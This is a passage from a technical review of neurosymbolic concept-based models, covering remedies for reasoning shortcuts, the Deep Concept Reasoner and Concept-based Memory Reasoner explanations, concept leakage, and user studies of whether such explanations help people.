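Takemura and Inoue attribute the improvement to a direct link between each network output and one statement in the rules. The evidence for this is mixed. NeurASP has such a link too, yet it learned none of the 6s. The wording of the rules also mattered in the test with sums. After the researchers added 0 + 2, NeurASP reached 97.4% with rules that listed the digits behind each sum, but only 41.1% with a general rule for addition. The matrix method's rules also list the digits, which comes close to supplying concept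 labels. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% even with no shortcut left. That is far below guessing, so shortcuts alone can't explain its failure. All of these tests used images of digits.

### Changing the network

Processing each object separately removed all 26 shortcuts in the simplified driving example. It also reduces the amount of data needed, because one classifier can work for all the objects. However, it requires an object detector in real photographs, and it doesn't help when the confusion is between properties of a single object, such as colour and shape in Kand-Logic.

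Andolfi and Giunchiglia change how the network decides which concept an image shows. Their network turns each image into a list of numbers, which gives the image a position in space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype. If dₖ is the distance from a new image x to the prototype of concept k, the probability of concept c is

p(c | x) = e^(−d_c²) / Σₖ e^(−dₖ²)

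where the sum covers all the alternatives, such as the ten digits. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the concepts get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Training combines the usual loss on final labels with a loss for misclassifying any concept-labelled examples held out from the prototype calculation. When the rules require a different reading of an image, the size of the update depends partly on how close the image is to each prototype, so the update favours concepts that fit the rules and whose prototypes resemble the image. Training an ordinary network on the same few concept labels does not favour such concepts on unlabelled images.

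The researchers used 10 labelled images for the even-or-odd task and 9 for Kand-Logic. For comparison, they pretrained ordinary networks on the same images plus more than 150 altered copies. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100.

| Task and method | Usual training | Pretrained on the labelled images | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Even or odd, semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
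| Even or odd, LTN | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Even or odd, CCN+ | 1 | 22 | 95 |
| Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Kand-Logic, semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Kand-Logic, LTN | 22 | 90 | 90 |

On the handwritten digits, using the ten images to build prototypes worked far better than pretraining on them. On Kand-Logic, where all examples of a shape or colour look much alike, almost all the gain came simply from having labelled images.

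Every concept should have at least one example. DeepProbLog's score on Kand-Logic fell from 94 to 65 when one concept had no examples, and to 42 when two had none. In theory, one example per concept removes as many shortcuts as labelling every image would, but only if all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. This condition is plausible for a red triangle, but much less so for "obstacle on the road".

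Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, combine prototypes with a stored list of solutions, so that designers don't have to write a new logic loss for every task. Their method, Soft-PNet, works in four steps:

1. Before training, a program generates combinations of concepts and stores them with the labels they lead to.
2. For each training example, the method selects several stored combinations that give the correct label. It regularly tries to replace them with better ones.
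3. It weights each combination by how well the images match the prototypes.
4. It trains the network towards the weighted average of these combinations.

Suppose two digits add up to 10 and the method has selected the pairs (4, 6) and (9, 1). The prototypes give the first image 0.5 for 4 and 0.4 for 9, and the second 0.6 for 6 and 0.1 for 1. The products are 0.30 and 0.04, so in the simplest version the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Training then raises the first image's value for 4 towards 0.88.

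The table shows the percentage of concepts recognised over ten runs for Soft-PNet, the semantic loss with prototypes, and an older method that searches the solutions without prototypes.

| Task | Search without prototypes | Semantic loss with prototypes | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | 27.3 ± 11.5 | 85.4 ± 17.2 | 96.4 ± 6.3 |
| 4 × 4 Visual Sudoku | 31.8 ± 16.0 | 98.8 ± 0.3 | 98.6 ± 0.6 |
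| Kand-Logic | – | 91.5 ± 2.3 | 90.3 ± 2.2 |

Soft-PNet's lead on the first task is doubtful, because Andolfi and Giunchiglia had reported 98% for the same semantic-loss method. The time saving is clearer, since a pass through the Sudoku data took 21.5 seconds instead of 43.4. Keeping several solutions for each example was essential, because digit accuracy on Sudoku fell to 73.0% with only one. Designers still have to supply the list of solutions and a way of moving between them for each task. If a task has too many solutions to sample well, the model may learn the concepts less accurately.

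### Checking a task before training

Designers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training with countrss, a program in the rsbench library. It represents each possible misreading as a table of 0s and 1s that links true concept values to reported ones. It writes a logical formula that holds exactly when such a table gives the right label for every training example, and a model counter estimates the number of solutions. The user can set the margin of error and the probability that the estimate falls within it. To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the network reads each part of the input separately.

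*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* addresses the simpler question of whether any shortcut exists. Its program gives a solver the constraints from the rules and training examples, excludes the intended reading, and has the solver search for another reading that fits. If the solver proves that none exists, the task has no shortcuts of the kind tested. The problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but each of the eight published tests took about half a second or less.

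The solver also finds shortcuts that are more complicated than swapping two concepts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each digit is one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks the rule, but reading 0, 1, 2 as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1 does not. Labelling any one of the three images removes both shortcuts.

The solver found 35 shortcuts in the even-or-odd task, which are the 36 readings mentioned above minus the correct one. For BDD-OIA, it reached its limit of 10,000. That test used only a handful of artificial examples, so the full training data might rule out some of these shortcuts. The paper also describes a repair procedure that fixes the meaning of one concept at a time until no shortcut remains. For BDD-OIA, the procedure had to fix all 21 concepts, although it doesn't look for the smallest repair.

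### Checking a trained model

A developer who has some concept labels for testing can compare predicted concepts with true ones. One useful measure is concept collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never uses. A network that reads every digit as 3, 5 or 7 has a collapse of 0.7. The measure does not detect shortcuts that only swap values, such as reading every 3 as 5 and every 5 as 3.

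A developer who has no concept labels can train several models separately and compare the concepts they learn. If the task has no shortcuts, all models that fit the task labels perfectly must learn the same concepts, so any disagreement between them means that a shortcut exists. Agreement is only weak evidence that the concepts are correct, because all the models may have learned the same wrong meaning.

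### Making a model uncertain about ambiguous concepts

If no practical remedy removes a shortcut, the model can still assign low confidence to the affected concepts. BEARS, which Marconato and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains several concept predictors with a loss term that favours different solutions, then averages their predictions. If one predictor classifies a pedestrian as "pedestrian" and another as "red light", each concept gets a probability of 0.5. Confidence stays high for green lights if both predictors classify them correctly. Five to ten predictors were enough in practice, but each additional one increases the computation needed for training.

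Neurosymbolic diffusion models, by van Krieken and colleagues, need only one network. They start with all concepts hidden and fill them in over several steps, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. This lets them represent "either a pedestrian or a red light, but not both", which a model that treats concepts as independent can't do. According to Marconato and colleagues, these models match or improve on BEARS in calibration and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

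Song and Hoehndorf measured the calibration of BEARS with three predictors. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points, where lower is better.

| Task | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Trained on all concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving photographs, six concepts | 34.6 | 18.4 | 12.6 |
| MNIST addition | 13.7 | 11.2 | 0.1 |
| Digits 0 to 4, four sums | 23.3 | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| Logic with three binary digits | 10.5 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

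BEARS roughly halved the error on two tasks but increased it on the last. Better confidence values also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because a developer can ask people to label the concepts the model is least certain about. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better with BEARS than with an ordinary model, which is often confident about the wrong concepts.

### Results on real driving images

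Several remedies have improved the learned concepts on BDD-OIA, but none has made them reliable. The table gives concept F1 scores out of 100. Scores can't be compared across rows because the studies used different concepts and set-ups.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog, labels only | With the remedy | All concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision, 21 concepts | 39.4 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Prototypes, 21 concepts | 8 | 16 | – |
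| Soft rules, six concepts | 30.9 | 36.2 | 45.6 |
| BEARS, six concepts | 30.9 | 29.1 | 45.6 |

For the prototypes, Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts, making 2,646 judgements, less than 1% of the number in the full training set. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network at least distinguished more situations. The F1 score rose by 8 points, but the scores had spreads of 13 and 15 points. Galván-López and colleagues have not yet tried Soft-PNet on driving images.

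The soft rules gave a small but more consistent gain, beating the next-best method without concept labels by 3.2 points over ten runs. They did not improve calibration, and the calibration error was 35.1 points. Dividing by the total weight of all combinations was essential, since the concept score fell to 11.3 without it. Label accuracy stayed between 76% and 77% in all these versions, even with full concept supervision.

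## Can people rely on the explanations these models give?

An explanation from a logic layer correctly describes how the model derived the label from the concepts, but not how the network derived the concepts from the image. The concepts' names can be misleading, and if the model learned its own rules, those can be wrong too.

### Concepts, rules and most probable facts

In the earlier driving example, the network gives 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian", and a probabilistic logic layer that treats the two as independent gives "stop" a probability of 0.92. A user can get three kinds of explanation for this result:

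- The concept values show what the network recognised, here a likely red light and an unlikely pedestrian.
- The rule, or a proof that uses it, shows how those values lead to the label. A red light is enough to require stopping.
- The most probable set of facts is the likeliest combination of concepts that leads to the label. Here it is a red light without a pedestrian, with a probability of 0.72.

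The most probable facts are the easiest explanation to read, but they leave out the alternatives. Given that the car should stop, there is a 78% chance (0.72 / 0.92) that the light is red and there is no pedestrian. In the other 22% of cases there is a pedestrian, who is missing from the explanation. The problem grows with the number of alternatives. If two digits add up to 9 and all ten possible pairs are equally likely, the pair in the explanation has a 10% chance of being right.

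None of the three explains why the network produced the 0.9. The explanation would be the same whether the network responded to the traffic light or to the brake lights of the car in front.

A rule explains a label only if the model used the rule to derive the label. For a network trained only with a logic loss, quoting the traffic rule to explain a label would be a guess about what the network learned.

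### The Deep Concept Reasoner

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which writes a new rule for every input. It represents each concept by a degree of truth and by an embedding, a longer list of numbers. The embedding holds more information, but its individual numbers have no meaning that a person could read. DCR uses the embeddings to build the rule and the degrees of truth to evaluate it:

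1. A role network reads each concept's embedding and outputs a number φ. A value near 1 means that the concept enters the rule as it is, and a value near 0 means that it enters negated.
2. A relevance network reads the same embedding and outputs a number ψ. A value near 0 removes the concept from the rule.
3. Fuzzy logic evaluates the rule. Barbiero and colleagues use the Gödel t-norm, so for a concept with degree of truth c the formulas are

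signed value ℓ = min( max(1 − φ, c), max(1 − c, φ) )

contribution = max(1 − ψ, ℓ)

The label's degree of truth is the smallest contribution. The paper's example is a rule for bananas, which are yellow and not round but can be soft or hard. With some illustrative values, the calculation looks like this:

| Concept | c | Role φ | Relevance ψ | Signed value ℓ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
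| yellow | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| soft | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The result is 0.8, and the rule reads "banana if yellow and not round".

The Gödel t-norm makes this result easy to trace because a single concept determines it, in this case "round". Multiplying the three contributions would give 0.65 instead, and even "soft", which the rule leaves out, would lower the result.

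DCR rounds its numbers to true or false when it shows a rule to a person. Because it uses Gödel logic, the rounded rule agrees with the fuzzy one unless a value is exactly 0.5. The two could disagree if it used the product t-norm.

### How good are DCR's rules?

On MNIST addition, DCR got 97.4% of the sums right without being given the rules of addition. It was about as accurate as DeepProbLog and a Logic Tensor Network, which were both given those rules from the start. From 10,000 training examples, DCR produced 101 different rules. One hundred were the correct sums for all the pairs of digits, and the other, 3 + 6 = 8, came from a single example.

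The training data had no digit labels, only sums, so after training the researchers had to work out which digit each output in those rules stood for. Without those labels, the network could also have encoded the image in the full pattern of its ten probabilities. To prevent this, the researchers made the network select one digit each time and trained a second predictor that used only the concept values.

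DCR's rules averaged one to three concepts on three small synthetic tasks and on photographs of celebrities. To predict whether a molecule causes mutations, DCR used 30 concepts that another program had extracted from a trained network. Its rules for that task averaged 13.6 concepts, while a decision tree's averaged 4.8.

Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether the concepts that DCR ranks as relevant matter to its predictions. They flipped concepts between true and false, starting with the most relevant, and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. Lower scores are better. On the synthetic tasks, DCR scored about as well as a decision tree or better. On the molecules DCR did worse, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.19 for the tree and 0.25 for LIME, a tool that explains another model's predictions without looking inside it. The margins of error were large.

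In most of the tasks, small changes to the input left DCR's explanations unchanged, while LIME's changed a lot. Stability is useful, but a stable explanation can still be wrong, as when a model always mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

DCR's main limitation is that it has no fixed set of rules to read before the model is in use. A developer can join the rules from the training data with "or", but Barbiero and colleagues warn that the combined formula may not match how the model reasons. *CLMN* (2025) uses similar role and relevance networks for text. It warns that a classifier using only the learned rules would perform badly because it would not make full use of the underlying features.

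### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, address this limitation with the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR). Several of them had also worked on DCR. CMR learns a limited number of rules during training and keeps them in a rulebook. In each rule, every concept is positive, negative or irrelevant. For a new image, one network predicts the concepts and another, the selector, gives each rule a probability. The probability of the label is

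P(label) = Σⱼ P(rule j selected) · P(rule j true)

Suppose the rulebook for "apple" contains "red and round" and "green and round". The selector gives these rules probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the concept values are 0.9 for red, 0.05 for green and 0.95 for round. The probability of "apple" is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.69.

The rulebook is fixed after training, so a developer can read it and a program can prove properties of it. Debot and colleagues proved that a model trained on photographs of celebrities never predicts wavy hair when the concept "bald" is true. The proof holds whichever rule the selector picks, because every rule for wavy hair that could ever be true contained "not bald". *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of check for a model that also uses learned rules to predict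 some of its concepts.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the bird data, where it gives the area under the ROC curve and 50 is chance. All the models that use concepts were trained with concept labels.

| Model | Digit sums | Digit sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | Celebrity faces | Bird species | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree on concepts | 96.7 | 77.6 | 49.6 | 51.8 | 83.2 |
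| DCR | 90.7 | 92.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| CMR | 97.3 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Network without concepts | 83.3 | 83.3 | 65.3 | 64.1 | 88.7 |

CMR beat DCR on every task in the table. Debot and colleagues also checked CMR's rules on two tasks involving digits, and it recovered all the correct rules in every run. In one task, the digits were coloured and the label was "odd" or "even", and CMR correctly marked colour as irrelevant.

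People can edit the rulebook too. When the researchers made the rulebook too small for all the sums, CMR learned some wrong rules. They then added a few correct rules by hand midway through training, and in every run the model corrected the others.

In the second column of the table, the concepts for 0 and 1 are missing, and the remaining concepts can't distinguish a 0 from a 1. The decision tree lost 19 points, but CMR lost fewer than 3, so its selector must have supplied the missing information. This keeps CMR accurate but makes its explanations less complete. A rule such as "the first image shows none of the digits from 2 to 9, and the second shows a 5" fits both 0 + 5 and 1 + 5, so the selector determines the answer and the rule doesn't explain why it was chosen.

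Debot and colleagues prove that the selector can produce either label, whatever the concepts are, if the rulebook contains three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept and one that requires the absence of every concept. At least one of the last two is false for any image, so the selector can always choose a true rule or a false one. Training rewards rules that resemble the examples they apply to, which makes meaningless rules less likely, but the selector is still an ordinary network whose choices people cannot interpret.

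### Wrong concepts with wrong rules

When a model learns both its concepts and its rules, errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call this a joint reasoning shortcut.

In their example, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model could learn just two concept values, 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, and subtract the second value from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1 for the three kinds of pair, which matches every training label. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 when the answer should be 1. Someone who read the learned rule would see subtraction instead of addition, and odd/even values instead of digits.

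In a joint shortcut, no renaming of the model's concepts makes both the concepts and the rules correct. Wrong names alone don't count as a shortcut, because training doesn't specify what each concept is called. If the model swapped 2 and 7 in both the concepts and the rules, a person could match the names afterwards and the explanations would be correct.

Learning the rules greatly increases the number of wrong solutions. For this task with the digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the model has to learn it.

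They then trained several models on the task with all ten digits and no concept labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The score for rules measures how well the learned rules work when given the correct digits, and chance is about 50.

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, with the rule given | 99 | 43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 90 | 9 | 54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, fuzzy logic | 94 | 7 | 52 |
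| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic logic | 99 | 7 | 50 |

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts, then predicts the label from them with a learned layer, often a simple one. Deep Symbolic Learning learns a table of rules. Both of its versions had a concept collapse of 0.80, the value we would expect if they had reduced the ten digits to two values.

Most of these models learned both the digits and the rules correctly on ordinary MNIST addition, which has no shortcuts. DCR's hundred correct sums come from the same task, so they don't show that DCR would find the right rules for a task with shortcuts.

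Correct concepts don't guarantee correct rules either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the three kinds of pair from the example, then tested it on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. The table gives its label scores.

| Training | Familiar pairs | Even, then odd |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99 | 1 |
| With examples of how digits determine the label | 99 | 1 |
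| With digit labels | 97 | 40 |
| With both | 97 | 97 |

With digit labels alone, the model could recognize the digits but often applied the wrong rule to the new pairs. The score of 1 in the first two rows fits the subtraction shortcut, which gets every such pair wrong. Most remedies for ordinary shortcuts didn't help when the model also had to learn the rules. Contrastive learning reduced concept collapse but didn't improve the concept scores or the rules.

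### Concept leakage

A concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, even if the network's predictions of that concept are mostly correct. Suppose a network gives "red light" a value of 0.97 when the road is clear and 0.91 when there is also a pedestrian. Both values mean "red light" to a person, but a learned layer can use the difference to detect the pedestrian. Researchers call this concept leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a user can then no longer read the value as the probability that the concept is present.

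*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a model that has to tell odd digits from even ones with only two active concepts. Two yes-or-no answers can't separate ten digits, but concept values between 0 and 1 can preserve some of the image's structure.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

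Here y is the label, c the concepts as yes-or-no values, and ĉ the concepts as exact values between 0 and 1. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much the exact values reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the yes-or-no values. Leakage is zero if the exact values add no information about the label.

The extra information can be about the label or about other concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls these task leakage and inter-concept leakage, respectively.

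Debot and colleagues removed this channel in their comparison by rounding the concept values before the label layer used them. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), models with concept embeddings tend to leak more than ordinary bottleneck models. DCR evaluates its rules on degrees of truth, but it builds them from embeddings, so extra information can still affect which rule the user sees. Human-written rules leave less room for leakage because they can't learn to decode small differences in concept values.

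*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two practical tests for leakage, which occurs when a model's final predictions use information other than the named concepts. In the first, researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so if the model still predicts the final labels well, there must be leakage. The second test replaces the model's concept values with the correct ones, which makes predictions worse if the model relies on hidden information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test, while an existing model, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

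### Correcting a concept

The second leakage test resembles correcting a model's concepts, which supporters often present as a main advantage of these models. For example, a doctor who sees that the model has missed a symptom can correct that concept, and the model will recompute the diagnosis. Debot and colleagues report that such corrections consistently improved CMR's accuracy, about as much as they improved the accuracy of competing models.

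Correcting one concept works well when the other concepts are right. But suppose the driving network has learned to report "red light" for every pedestrian. When a pedestrian is crossing and there is no traffic light, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the car stops. If a user notices the false red light and corrects only that concept, the decision changes to "go" while the pedestrian is still crossing. To prevent this, the user would have to check every concept that the rule mentions.

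Correcting a concept also has a limited effect in models that select their own rules. CMR's selector uses the image as input, so the correction doesn't change which rules it is likely to select. If an error in processing the image led it to select the wrong rule, the model still applies that rule to the corrected value.

### Do explanations help people?

In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed research that uses rules, logic and other symbols to explain neural networks. They searched four databases for work from January 2017 to June 2025 and found 49,836 records, or 30,117 after removing duplicates. Limiting the search to leading journals and conferences left 3,749. A program grouped these by topic and picked 535 representative papers for closer screening. The final set has 273 studies, including 11 that experts suggested during peer review.

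| Type of method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Extracts rules from a trained network | 79 |
| Adds rules during training | 71 |
| Builds symbolic reasoning into the model | 123 |

Stan and colleagues conclude that studies with human subjects are scarce. Their selection may exaggerate the scarcity, because their conference list covers fields such as machine learning, logic, vision and databases but omits CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, where many user studies appear. Still, their finding suggests that the researchers who build these models seldom test the explanations on people.

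In the largest user study that Stan and colleagues discuss, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 participants and found that people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Too much information seems to have been one reason. The result concerns transparent models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about logical rules over learned concepts. Stan and colleagues also cite a review by Kliegr and colleagues (2021) of twenty cognitive biases that can distort how people read rules, such as a preference for rules that confirm what they already believe.

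Long rules are also hard to follow. Stan and colleagues cite the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and DCR's rules for molecules had nearly twice that many.

The plant study by Stein and colleagues provides more direct evidence, since people often disagreed with the concepts behind correct identifications. But the researchers had asked them to check the concepts, and users who see a correct answer with a plausible reason may not do so.

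Traceable rules are most useful when something has gone wrong, because a developer can see whether a concept or a rule caused the error. In one of Barbiero and colleagues' tests, DCR's concepts and rule were both correct, and the dataset's label was wrong. Stan and colleagues say that auditors can store rules, compare versions and check them against legal requirements. Anyone can also compare a concept such as "red light" with the photograph, which is much easier than judging a list of numbers from inside a network.

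People are most at risk of trusting a false explanation when the label is right, because shortcuts and leakage can make the explanation false while leaving the label correct. Readable rules can also omit information the model uses. Stan and colleagues describe a bank that forbids its model to use postcodes, to prevent discrimination between neighbourhoods. The model may still infer the postcode from property values and the types of local business, and an auditor who reads only the rules would find no postcode in them.
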